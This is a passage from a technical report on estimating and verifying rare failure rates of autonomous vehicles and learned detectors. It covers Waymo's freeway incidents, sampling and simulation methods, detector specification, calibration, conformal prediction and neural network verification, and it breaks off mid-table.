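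The reason was that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports Waymo's statement that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The company then stopped freeway rides in every city but continued to operate on ordinary streets.

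Waymo had already tried to solve the problem. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents, and in June told federal regulators about more than a dozen occasions on which its cars had entered closed work zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Four months later they were driving into construction zones again. As Littlewood and Strigini explained, only a long period without the failure can show that a repair has worked.

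In December 2025 Waymo also recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. It recalled more than 3,000 over a fault that led some cars to drive into standing water. Meanwhile, Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling.

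These facts are compatible because closed work zones and stopped school buses make up a tiny part of all driving, so a car can handle them badly without much effect on its average. But the risk to people who work in those zones could be far above the average, which is the problem Koopman and Widen raised with a single overall number. The absence of injuries so far is weak evidence that the behaviour is harmless. Even if a dozen cars entered work zones and hurt nobody, the true chance of an injury on each occasion could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

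Counting such mistakes gives earlier warning than counting injuries, because the mistakes are more frequent. It also makes a specific requirement testable. California wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, but it has not published a numerical limit. If it allowed at most one incursion in 10,000 closed work zones, the rule of three would require 30,000 encounters with such zones and no incursion. Miles driven without encountering a closed work zone would not count towards that total.

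## Estimating rare failures with simulation and physical models

The yard truck needs 12 million encounters without a brake failure, which would take the port 1,200 days. A simulator can run encounters on many computers at once without endangering anyone, and engineers can repeat the whole test whenever the software changes. They can also simulate mostly dangerous encounters, which makes rare failures much quicker to study. But Salako and Muhammad point out that such methods typically need full prior distributions, detailed data or validated simulation models.

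### Failure regions

Engineers can describe an encounter by a list of numbers $x$, such as the truck's speed, the distance at which the worker comes into view and the brightness of the light. Each combination is one point in a space of possible scenarios. The failure region $F$ contains all the points at which the truck would not stop in time. If $\pi(x)$ is the operational profile, the failure probability is the part of the profile that lies inside the failure region:

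$$p = \int_F \pi(x)\,dx$$

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define the failure probability of a road vehicle this way in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025).

Agrell and colleagues draw the operating scenarios and the failure scenarios as two overlapping ellipses, with a line through both marking the designer's stated limits. The areas in the diagram do not represent probabilities. The truck might fail in every hailstorm, which would be a large region of the diagram, but the port might see only one hailstorm in ten years. A narrow range of low sun angles could matter far more if it occurs every clear evening during the shift change.

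### Importance sampling

Suppose a single number, the load, measures how hard the truck has to brake in an encounter. Engineers scale the load so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and they assume it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The truck fails when the load exceeds 5. The failure probability is then 2.9 in ten million, slightly above the truck's limit of 2.5 in ten million.

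In plain sampling, a computer draws loads at random from the bell curve and counts how many exceed 5. The relative error after $n$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 10 per cent requires

$$n \approx \frac{1}{0.1^2 \times p} \approx 350 \text{ million}$$

runs. If each run took one second on one computer, the job would take 11 years.

Importance sampling draws the loads from a different curve, here a bell curve centred on 5, so about half the runs fail. These loads are far more common in the simulation than in the port, so each failure must count for much less than one. Its weight is the true probability density of the load divided by the density in the simulation:

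$$w(x) = e^{\,12.5 - 5x}$$

A failure at a load of 5 has a weight of 3.7 millionths, and one at a load of 6 has a weight of 25 billionths. Engineers add up the weights of all the failures and divide by the number of runs. This estimate is correct on average, and about 570 runs are enough for a 10 per cent error. At one second per run, that takes less than ten minutes.

The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) bases the curve on the shape of the failure region around the most likely failure, which in this example is a load of exactly 5. This works less well when there are several failure regions. Suppose the truck also fails at loads below −5, because very gentle braking triggers a separate software fault. The true failure probability doubles to 5.7 in ten million, but runs centred on 5 almost never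 reach the second region, so the simulation would still give an estimate of 2.9 in ten million, with an apparent error of 10 per cent.

### When the assumed profile is wrong

If the real loads have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is 2.7 in a million, nearly ten times the calculated figure and eleven times the truck's limit. Running more simulations can't reveal the mistake, because the computer takes both the loads and the weights from the assumed curve. More runs only bring the estimate closer to the same wrong number. Plain sampling has the same problem.

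Measuring about 400 real encounters in the port would usually be enough to show that the standard deviation is 1.1 and not 1, so a few days of measurement could improve the estimate more than another billion simulation runs. But 400 measurements cannot show whether the loads still follow a bell curve five standard deviations from the average, where almost none of them fall. Engineers have to justify that part of the curve another way, for instance from the physical limits on how suddenly a person can appear.

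DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* lists three conditions for a simulated failure probability to hold: the simulator must reflect the real system well enough, the assumed operating distribution must be appropriate, and the statistical method's own conditions must be met.

### Subset simulation

Importance sampling works best when engineers already know roughly where the failures are. Subset simulation finds its way there in stages. The computer first draws 1,000 ordinary loads and keeps the highest tenth, which in this example lie above about 1.28. It then generates 1,000 new loads above that level by making small random changes to the ones it kept, again keeps the highest tenth, and continues:

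| Stage | Level that a tenth of the runs exceed | Probability of exceeding it in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 1 in a million |

In a seventh stage, about 29 per cent of the runs exceed the failure limit of 5. Multiplying the shares from all seven stages gives an estimated failure probability of $0.1^6 \times 0.29$, or 2.9 in ten million. With 7,000 runs, the estimate has a relative error of at least 24 per cent, and usually more because the new loads resemble the ones they were generated from. The method is therefore less efficient than well-aimed importance sampling, but it doesn't require guessing the failure region in advance.

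The method needs a measure of how close each run came to failing, and near-misses must lead towards the failures. This holds for braking, because a truck that stops 10 centimetres from a worker would hit the worker at a slightly higher speed. If a detector never recognises one kind of jacket, there may be no near-misses to follow. The truck stops well short of everyone else but doesn't brake at all for a worker in that jacket, so the stages may not lead to that failure.

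### Searching for likely failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks for a simulator: finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. Engineers can do all three without the access to the system's internal workings that formal proof requires. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for starting with the probability, because a good estimate also yields failures and shows which is most likely.

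Adaptive stress testing performs the second task. A learning program disturbs the simulation at every moment, for example by shifting the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position. The program loses points for unlikely disturbances and for runs that end without a collision, with a larger penalty the further apart the vehicles stayed. Over hundreds of runs, it learns which fairly plausible disturbances cause a crash.

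An adversarial search tries to cause crashes, so the share of its runs that end in a crash doesn't measure how often the system would crash in service. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such searches also tend to settle on a single failure, so a developer who repairs it may still have many others to find.

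### Fast approximations that choose the next test

Some physical simulations take days per run, so even 570 runs are too many. Engineers can instead fit a fast approximation to the few results they have. Agrell and colleagues recommend a Gaussian process, a statistical model that passes exactly through the known results and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions elsewhere. This uncertainty is small near a completed run and grows with distance from it.

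Agrell and colleagues compare several ways to choose 15 runs for a function with two inputs. Many engineers change one input at a time from a baseline. Here, this gave an approximation that matched all 15 results but was badly wrong between them. Spreading the runs more randomly worked better. A third approach began with five scattered runs and placed each new run where the approximation was least certain. This approach favoured the edges of the operating range, and they think it would most probably have exposed the fault in the Mercedes A-class.

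To assess safety, DNV proposes a procedure called adaptive virtual system testing (ADVISE), which concentrates test runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios. Runs far from that boundary add little information, and a physical test in the unsafe region could hurt someone.

A map of the boundary is not yet a probability. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, supply the missing step. A Gaussian process first finds the likely failure region. The computer then draws a share $\alpha$ of its runs from that region and the rest from the ordinary operating distribution, so that it has some chance of hitting failures the Gaussian process overlooked. This mixture also keeps every weight below $1/(1-\alpha)$, which makes it possible to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability:

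$$\bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\bar{Z}$ is the weighted failure rate, $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the weighted results, $N$ is the number of runs, and the limit holds with confidence $1-\beta$.

In a simulation of a car braking behind another, the failure probability was 0.8 per cent, and the new upper limit approached it much faster than the limit from plain sampling did. The gain was smaller for a drone with twelve variables, partly because the Gaussian process missed some failures. After a million runs, the new limit was 1.38 per cent and the limit from plain sampling was 1.43 per cent, against a true value of about 1.37 per cent.

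These failures were tens of thousands of times more common than the truck's failures are allowed to be. At the truck's limit of 2.5 in ten million, the last term of the formula alone requires more than 34 million runs for 95 per cent confidence. The rule of three requires only 12 million, provided none of them fails. The formula needs more runs because it has to allow for a failure region that the Gaussian process might have missed completely. The estimate from 570 runs in the earlier example did not allow for this.

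| Method | What it produces | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | A failure probability | Any failure much rarer than one in the number of runs |
| Importance sampling | A failure probability | Failure regions far from where it samples |
| Subset simulation | A failure probability | Failures that no near-misses lead up to |
| Adaptive stress testing | Examples of likely failures | Failures of a different kind from those it has found |
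| Gaussian process | A map of the failure boundary, and a probability if engineers combine it with sampling | Failures that depend on many inputs or appear abruptly |

### Combining data with physics

All these methods need a simulator that is accurate in situations nobody has tried. Agrell and colleagues argue that data alone cannot provide one, and they illustrate this with golf. A professional tournament produces about 8,500 shots, not counting putts, and a program that learned from them could choose a good club for any distance. Its advice would be useless on the moon, where there is almost no air. Spin has no effect there, so the club that launches the ball most steeply sends it farthest. That club is the pitching wedge, which gives the shortest shots on Earth of the clubs they compare. We can predict this from the equations for a ball in flight, without any data from the moon.

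The equations do not describe how much golfers' aim and swing vary, so that variation has to be estimated from the shot data. Agrell and colleagues therefore want engineers to use data for the variation and physics for conditions the data do not cover.

Their account of the A-class uses equally simple physics. Let $b$ be half the distance between a vehicle's left and right wheels, $h$ the height of its centre of mass, $r$ the radius of the turn, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ the friction between tyres and road. In a steady turn, the vehicle tips over or skids above the speeds

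$$v_{\text{tip}} = \sqrt{\frac{g\,r\,b}{h}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad v_{\text{skid}} = \sqrt{\mu\, g\, r}$$

so it tips before it skids if $b/h$ is smaller than $\mu$. Suppose that $b$ is 1 metre for the yard truck and that a loaded container raises its centre of mass to 2 metres. In a turn with a radius of 15 metres it would tip at 31 km/h, before it reached the 37 km/h at which it would skid on dry ground. The builders can learn this before they have built a truck.

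The formula treats the vehicle as rigid. A driver who swerves one way and then back also rocks the body on its suspension, so a car could pass this check and still roll over in the moose test. Agrell and colleagues accept that the physics of a real car is more complex, but think that before building an A-class, the manufacturer could have found the lowest speed at which it would tip.

Physical knowledge can also restrict a learned model directly. Agrell and colleagues describe three kinds of constraint:

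- an upper or lower bound on the output
- monotonicity, which means that the output only ever rises, or only ever falls, as an input increases
- convexity, which means that the curve bends upwards throughout

For example, the truck's tipping speed can only fall as its centre of mass rises, and its braking distance is a convex function of its speed. A model constrained to follow these rules cannot predict an implausible dip between two measurements, and people can trust its predictions further from the data.

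This approach needs a known mechanism. Agrell and colleagues limit their argument to problems where engineers have access to causal knowledge, at least in principle. Recognising people in an open street falls outside that limit, because no equation connects the brightness of a million pixels to the presence of a person. Even plausible constraints do not always hold. A nearer person is usually easier to detect, but perhaps not when only an arm and half a torso fit into the picture, and more light helps only until it causes glare. Gaussian processes don't solve this either, since they need more and more runs as the number of inputs grows.

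Physics can still narrow down what the detector has to do. If the truck travels at 15 km/h, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 5 metres to stop. The builders therefore need data on how often the detector fails to report a worker who is still at least 5 metres away.

### Results from simulated driving

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used importance sampling to estimate the crash rate of Autoware.Universe, a complete open-source driving system. They tested it in a simulated copy of a University of Michigan test track with roundabouts and traffic lights. Over about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

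The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes the method. At each moment, the simulation picks the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes it drive dangerously more often than a real driver would. It then weights each lap by how probable that behaviour is in real traffic. The choice of vehicle assumes that the system under test reacts like a human driver. If the system makes a mistake that no human would make, the simulation does not produce more of the situations that lead to it, so the mistake turns up no more often than in plain sampling.

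The result is also a weaker test of the method than it looks. A system that crashes once every 330 miles does not need importance sampling, because 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation would measure its crash rate to within about 10 per cent. And Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of all other road users, so they tested its decisions but not its perception, which is the main concern for the yard truck.

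The simulation was more useful for finding specific faults. In one roundabout, the car got stuck whenever another vehicle was in a particular position beside it, and the developers fixed the error after Liu and colleagues reported it. In separate tests of 14 driving skills, the system passed only 6. It never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk but hit those who crossed elsewhere in 79 per cent of the tests.

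Commercial systems are harder to break. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial driverless truck, in simulations where another vehicle cuts in front of it. They added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position:

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
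|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | None |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6 per cent |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 9 runs |

Like subset simulation, diffusion-based sampling repeatedly selects the most dangerous runs. It trains a generative model, of the kind that produces images, on the most dangerous 30 per cent, then does the same with new runs. It found far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were more varied and came from more probable position errors. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could no longer have braked hard enough. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

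By the rule of three, the 2,000 runs without a collision show only that fewer than about one run in 670 ends in a collision. The other two rows give no numerical estimate of the risk. Warner and colleagues assumed the largest sensor errors that a safety specification might allow, rather than measuring those of a real sensor, so a real truck with better sensors should do at least as well.

Many developers test mainly with challenging scenarios they have chosen in advance. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues called for a statistical foundation for this practice, because it leaves open when to stop testing, how much risk remains, how simulator errors affect the result, and whether chosen scenarios improve safety more than random driving. They show with a simple model that the last question has no general answer.

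Suppose the port sorts encounters into 100 kinds and can afford 10,000 simulated tests. The truck has one fault, which makes it miss one crouching worker in 100. The port can run 100 tests of each kind, or it can draw all 10,000 at random from the operational profile:

| How often workers crouch | Failure probability from the fault | Chance that random tests find it | Chance that 100 tests of each kind find it |
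|---|---|---|---|
| One encounter in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 per cent | 63 per cent |
| One encounter in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99 per cent | 63 per cent |

Chosen scenarios are much better at finding the rare fault, but random tests are better at finding the common one, which does a thousand times more harm if it stays in the truck. A developer who only counts the faults found could therefore prefer the worse method. The truck's limit is so strict that the port has to find both faults, so it needs both kinds of test.

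### Checking the simulator

A simulator can be wrong about the sensors, the vehicle or the people around the vehicle. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing methods for producing crashes in which other drivers stay aggressive throughout and never make an emergency manoeuvre. Real drivers usually brake or swerve when they see a crash coming, so a system that fails against the simulated drivers may be safer than it looks, or more dangerous if it would handle a sudden swerve badly.

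Liu and colleagues compared their simulated traffic with police statistics. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and real drivers in Michigan crashed 3.00 times. According to the companion paper, the researchers had repeatedly adjusted how often simulated drivers make various mistakes until the frequencies of different types of crash matched real statistics, so the close match partly reflects this adjustment. A stronger test would be to predict crashes in a city whose data were not used in the adjustment.

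Zhao and colleagues propose comparing a vehicle's failure rate on the road with its rate in simulation. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25 per cent. They want 95 per cent confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but these results give only 83 per cent. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91 per cent. After the engineers improve the simulator, its near-miss rate rises to 2.9 per cent and the comparison meets the 95 per cent requirement.

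They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtain a near-miss rate between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent, but that narrow range applies only to the simulator. The 500 real scenarios alone are compatible with a rate anywhere from 1.8 to 5.0 per cent, and running more simulations does not narrow that range.

This comparison doesn't work for rare failures, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The yard truck would almost certainly have no brake failures in 500 real encounters, so a simulator in which the brakes can never fail would match the record perfectly. The 500 encounters would show only that the failure probability is below about 0.6 per cent, which is 24,000 times the truck's limit.

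Zhao and colleagues therefore want evidence about how the simulator works and how well it was built, in addition to matching totals. The port could check the simulator part by part. Engineers can compare simulated stopping distances with measured ones on wet and dry ground. They can photograph a scene, rebuild it in the simulator and check whether the detector makes the same mistakes in both. They can also restage some of the simulated failures on closed ground. Liu and colleagues ran similar tests with a Tesla and a low robotic platform that carried a dummy child across the road. The car passed all ten tests, five with the child and five with a dummy vehicle. Even if the ten tests had been a random sample of such situations, the true failure probability could be as high as 26 per cent.

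Restaging simulated failures in the real world shows which of them are unrealistic, but it cannot reveal failures that the simulator never produces. Zhao and colleagues consider missing a real failure far more dangerous than simulating an unrealistic one. To look for missing failures, the port has to replay its real near-misses in the simulator. If a truck braked late for a worker in the yard but brakes in good time in the replay, the simulation lacks something that mattered.

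## Checking the learned component: specification, data and proof

Simulated encounters show whether the whole truck stops in time, but most of the doubt concerns one part, the detector that finds people in the camera images. Its developers can also examine this part directly. They can write down what it must do, check the data it learned from, and prove some facts about its output. Agrell and colleagues list three difficulties with using learned components where failures are rare and severe. The list comes from *Pitfalls of machine learning for tail events in high risk environments* (2018), a conference paper that all three of them co-wrote:

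- High stakes leave little room for wrong predictions.
- Severe outcomes are usually rare, so data on them are scarce and predictions about them are uncertain.
- Models that fit complicated data well are often opaque, so people can't easily tell when a model is wrong.

The difficulties are worse in combination. Developers could test an opaque model until they trusted it if severe events were common, and they could work out what a transparent model would do in a rare event without any data. The truck's detector is opaque, there is little data on severe events, and its errors can harm people. A film recommendation service also uses opaque models, but it has plenty of data and a bad recommendation harms nobody.

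### Specifying what the detector must do

The requirement "detect pedestrians" is too vague to test. It doesn't say whether a pedestrian includes a driver leaning out of a cab, a reflection in a window, or a boot sticking out from behind a wheel. Burton says that such a requirement has to define what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden a pedestrian can be and still have to be detected, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. Even with these definitions, nobody can state which patterns of pixels show a person. The training examples take the place of that missing specification, so any gap in the examples is also a gap in the specification.

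Burton recommends writing the requirement as a contract. It consists of assumptions $A$ about the input and its surroundings, and guarantees $G$ about the output $M(i)$:

$$\text{for every input } i:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

For the truck, the assumptions might be that the floodlights are on, the lens is clean and at least half of the person is visible. Burton lists four kinds of guarantee, which could look like this in the port:

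| Kind of guarantee | Example for the truck's detector |
|---|---|
| The task itself | Report every standing, walking or crouching person between 5 and 30 metres away |
| Accuracy | Locate each person to within half a metre, and never miss the same person in more than two images in a row |
| Robustness | Give the same answer when sensor noise changes the image slightly |
| Certainty | Attach a score that matches how often the answer is right |

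The detector can miss a worker without breaking the contract if the assumptions are false, for example when only the worker's head shows above a wheel. The truck can still kill that worker. Burton leaves it to a separate argument to show that the assumptions hold in operation. The port can help make them true by cleaning the lenses every shift and fencing off the gaps between stacks. Safety engineers normally restrict the domain like this to achieve a certain level of safety, while machine learning aims for a model that works in every environment, as the engineer George Pappas explains in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*.

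### Tracing a failure back to its cause

Burton does not expect anyone to prove such a contract for every input of a realistic system. Developers have to infer from several kinds of evidence that breaches are rare enough. To organise the evidence, Burton uses a causal model of how a weakness in a learned component leads to an accident. In the port, the chain could run as follows:

1. The training data contain no workers in grey rain capes.
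2. As a result, the detector is poor at recognising people in capes. Burton calls such a weakness an insufficiency.
3. A worker in a cape steps onto the truck's route, which is the triggering condition.
4. The detector reports that the route is clear.
5. The software that processes the detector's reports can bridge a gap of two images, but this gap is longer.
6. The truck does not brake.

Developers can break the chain before release by collecting images of capes, or during operation by adding a second sensor. They can also gather evidence at each link. A failure count for the whole truck covers only the last link, and Burton considers it too weak on its own because nobody can sample enough of the possible inputs. Targeted tests on people in rain gear would measure the insufficiency directly. If the evidence is still unconvincing, the developers improve the system and repeat the analysis.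 For many applications, Burton expects they will have to narrow the system's use.

The model is good for identifying missing evidence. But it has no method for combining the evidence into a failure probability, and an analyst who has not thought of rain capes will not start a chain with them.

Delseny and colleagues divide the causes of error inside the learning process more finely. Their white paper brought together specialists from aviation, rail and car companies, who considered only components that stop learning before release. They distinguish three errors:

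- Approximation error arises when even the best function in the chosen family differs from the correct one, for example because the network is too small.
- Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample, so the function that fits them best is not the best in the family.
- Optimisation error arises when the training procedure stops at a function that does not even fit the data as well as possible.

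More data reduces only the estimation error. All three errors are distances from a correct function that nobody has written down, so developers can't measure them directly for a pedestrian detector. Specifying the task is therefore one of the white paper's seven main challenges, along with assessing probabilities, resilience, the quality and representativeness of data, explainability, robustness and verifiability.

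### Covering the operating domain with data

To argue that their data cover the operating domain, developers usually list the factors that could affect detection and divide each into a few classes. For the truck they might choose four levels of light, four kinds of weather, five distances, six postures, ten types of clothing and four degrees of concealment, which makes 19,200 combinations. By the rule of three, developers need 300 independent images without a miss to show that the miss rate for one combination is below 1 per cent, so they need about 5.8 million images for all the combinations.

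Developers can save effort by covering only pairs of classes, such as crouching at dusk or a rain cape in fog. There are 440 pairs, and fewer than 100 well-chosen scenes can include them all. These scenes find faults that depend on one or two factors, but they may miss faults that depend on three. For example, if the detector fails only for a crouching person in a cape at dusk, the scenes may include every pair of those conditions but never all three together.

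A full grid can also make the data look more complete than they are. Three hundred images of the same worker fill a cell but amount to little more than one trial, and the grid covers only the factors somebody thought to list.

### Why test accuracy hides rare cases

Developers normally set aside part of their data before training and later measure the detector's accuracy on it. This shows whether the detector has learned to generalise or has memorised its examples. But the held-out images come from the same collection as the training images, so anything missing from the training data is probably missing from the test too. If developers split a video at random, nearly identical neighbouring images can end up in both the training and test sets, and the test then partly measures memorisation. Holding out whole days, or a whole port, makes the test fairer.

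Rare cases barely affect the result, as with the unusual coat in the earlier example, and there are too few of them to measure separately. If only ten held-out images show a crouching person and the detector finds all ten, its true miss rate for crouching people could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Accuracy can also make a rare-event detector look more useful than it is. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) give this warning in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, with case studies from monitoring medicines for side effects. A port's trucks might have an alarm for people lying on the ground, who appear in one image in 100,000. If the alarm catches 99 per cent of them and goes off falsely in one image in 1,000, it is right about 99.9 per cent of all images. But only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine, so a port that stopped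 a truck for every alarm would soon switch the function off.

### When conditions drift

Test results also lose their value when conditions differ from those in the data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes racing drones that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily beat the drones.

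Even a smaller shift in the data can raise the error rate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for a network that recognises German road signs. It misclassified 3.6 per cent of the German test images, 11.8 per cent of the Belgian ones and 18.5 per cent of the Chinese ones. The foreign tests contained only types of sign that also exist in Germany, so the network had been trained on every type, but not on the Belgian or Chinese versions.

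If the only change is in how often each condition occurs, as when a port becomes rainier, developers can reweight the failure rates they have already measured for rain and dry weather, without new tests. Reweighting fails when something new appears, such as orange jackets in place of yellow ones, because nobody has measured a failure rate for it. Developers then need new data or a runtime monitor that detects unfamiliar images.

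### Scores that match the error rate

Most detectors give each answer a score between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as a probability. That reading is correct only if the detector is calibrated. In Burton's example, about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Neural networks often give scores that are too high. Developers can correct this with a separate set of labelled images, for instance by using them to choose a constant and dividing the network's raw scores by it before converting them to probabilities. If the constant is 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.88.

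A detector can be well calibrated and still perform badly. If a tenth of all images contain a person, a detector that gives every image a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration also does not remove the need for large tests, because checking that a claimed error probability of 2.5 in ten million is correct takes as many examples as measuring that probability directly.

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee without requiring the model's scores to be right. Suppose the detector also estimates how far away each worker is, and the truck needs a distance it can rely on. Developers proceed as follows:

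1. They collect 999 encounters that played no part in training and measure the true distances.
2. For each encounter, they record how much nearer the worker was than the detector estimated.
3. They sort these 999 errors and take the 990th smallest, say 0.8 metres.
4. In operation, the truck subtracts 0.8 metres from every estimate.

There is then a probability of at least 99 per cent that a new worker is at least as far away as the corrected distance. This is because, if the new encounter is of the same kind as the 999 others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, and only the top ten places exceed the limit. The method works for any model, although a bad model produces a large correction.

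The guarantee holds only if swapping the new encounter with any earlier one would leave the probabilities unchanged, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. If developers collect their data in summer, the guarantee does not extend to winter.

The guarantee is also an average over all encounters. If nine in ten happen by day, and the worker is then nearer than the corrected distance only 0.1 per cent of the time, the figure at night could be 9.1 per cent and the average would still be 1 per cent. Similarly, a calibrated score can be right on average but too high at night and too low by day. Developers can repeat the procedure with night encounters only, but they have to know in advance which conditions matter and collect enough data for each. No method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual situation without further assumptions.

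For the truck, there is also no estimated distance to correct if the detector misses a worker completely. Developers would also need at least four million encounters to lower the permitted error rate from 1 per cent to 2.5 in ten million. This is fewer than the 12 million required by the rule of three only because the conformal guarantee holds on average over the samples the developers might have drawn, whereas the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence.

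### Proving a property of a network

All the methods so far rely on samples. Developers can also search for inputs that make a model fail, but the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. Formal verification covers all of them at once, within limits. The developer chooses a set of inputs $X$ and a set of permitted outputs $Y$, and a program tries to prove that the network $f$ satisfies

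$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The program ends with a proof or a counterexample, unless it runs out of time.

A tiny network shows how this works. Suppose it decides how hard the truck brakes when it strays from the middle of its lane. The input $x$ is the truck's position in metres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The network has two neurons, each of which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero:

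$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = 2a + 2b$$

The output $y$ is the braking in m/s². Braking harder than 3 m/s² could shift the container, so the developers want to prove that $y \le 3$ for every position.

The simplest method calculates the range of each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 4. This does not prove that $y$ stays within the limit of 3. The range is too wide because the method treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, although both depend on $x$. An output of 4 would require the truck to be a metre to the left and a metre to the right at the same time.

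A better method keeps track of $x$ by bounding each neuron with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, $a$ is never above $(x+1)/2$ and $b$ is never above $(1-x)/2$. Therefore

$$y \le (x + 1) + (1 - x) = 2$$

and the property holds for every position, including the infinitely many that no test would try.

In larger networks the lines are often too loose as well, so the program splits the problem into cases, a method called "branch and bound". Here it could treat the left and right halves of the lane separately. Since $a$ is always zero on the left and $b$ is always zero on the right, even the simple ranges give $y \le 2$ in each half. Each neuron that can be either on or off may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could have up to $2^{300}$ cases, a number with 91 digits. The method is feasible only because good bounds settle huge groups of cases together.

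### From aircraft collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

The best-known early application is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of its 45 small networks has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used their Reluplex algorithm to check ten properties. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

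ACAS Xu is now one of 24 benchmarks in the regular part of the annual verification competition, with a limit of about two minutes for each of its 186 problems. The competition has grown quickly. Eight teams took part a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 eleven teams entered 13 tools:

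| Tool | Problems settled, out of 3,373 | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (first place) | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck (second place) | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| SuperSimple (a deliberately basic tool) | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI system Claude write Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck settled almost as many problems as the winner, which several universities have developed over a period of years.

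The winner settled 94 per cent of the problems, but more than a third of those ended in a counterexample, so the figure is not the share of networks that are safe. It also does not show that tools can check 94 per cent of real requirements, because the organisers and participants chose the problems to compare tools and removed many that were too easy.

Verification tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the tool that came fourth in the competition, and one for the winner. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers as it runs the network, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold on the real machine. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, and safety engineers should want such a proof before they rely on a tool.

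### Why a proof about images is not a failure probability

Most proofs about image networks concern tiny changes to a known picture. The developer takes a photograph that the network classifies correctly, allows every pixel to become slightly brighter or darker, and proves that the answer stays the same. Konstantin Kaulen trained networks specifically to make such proofs possible, and tried to verify them on 10,000 test images each:

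| Images | Largest change per pixel, as a share of the brightness range | Correct answers | Correct answers with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
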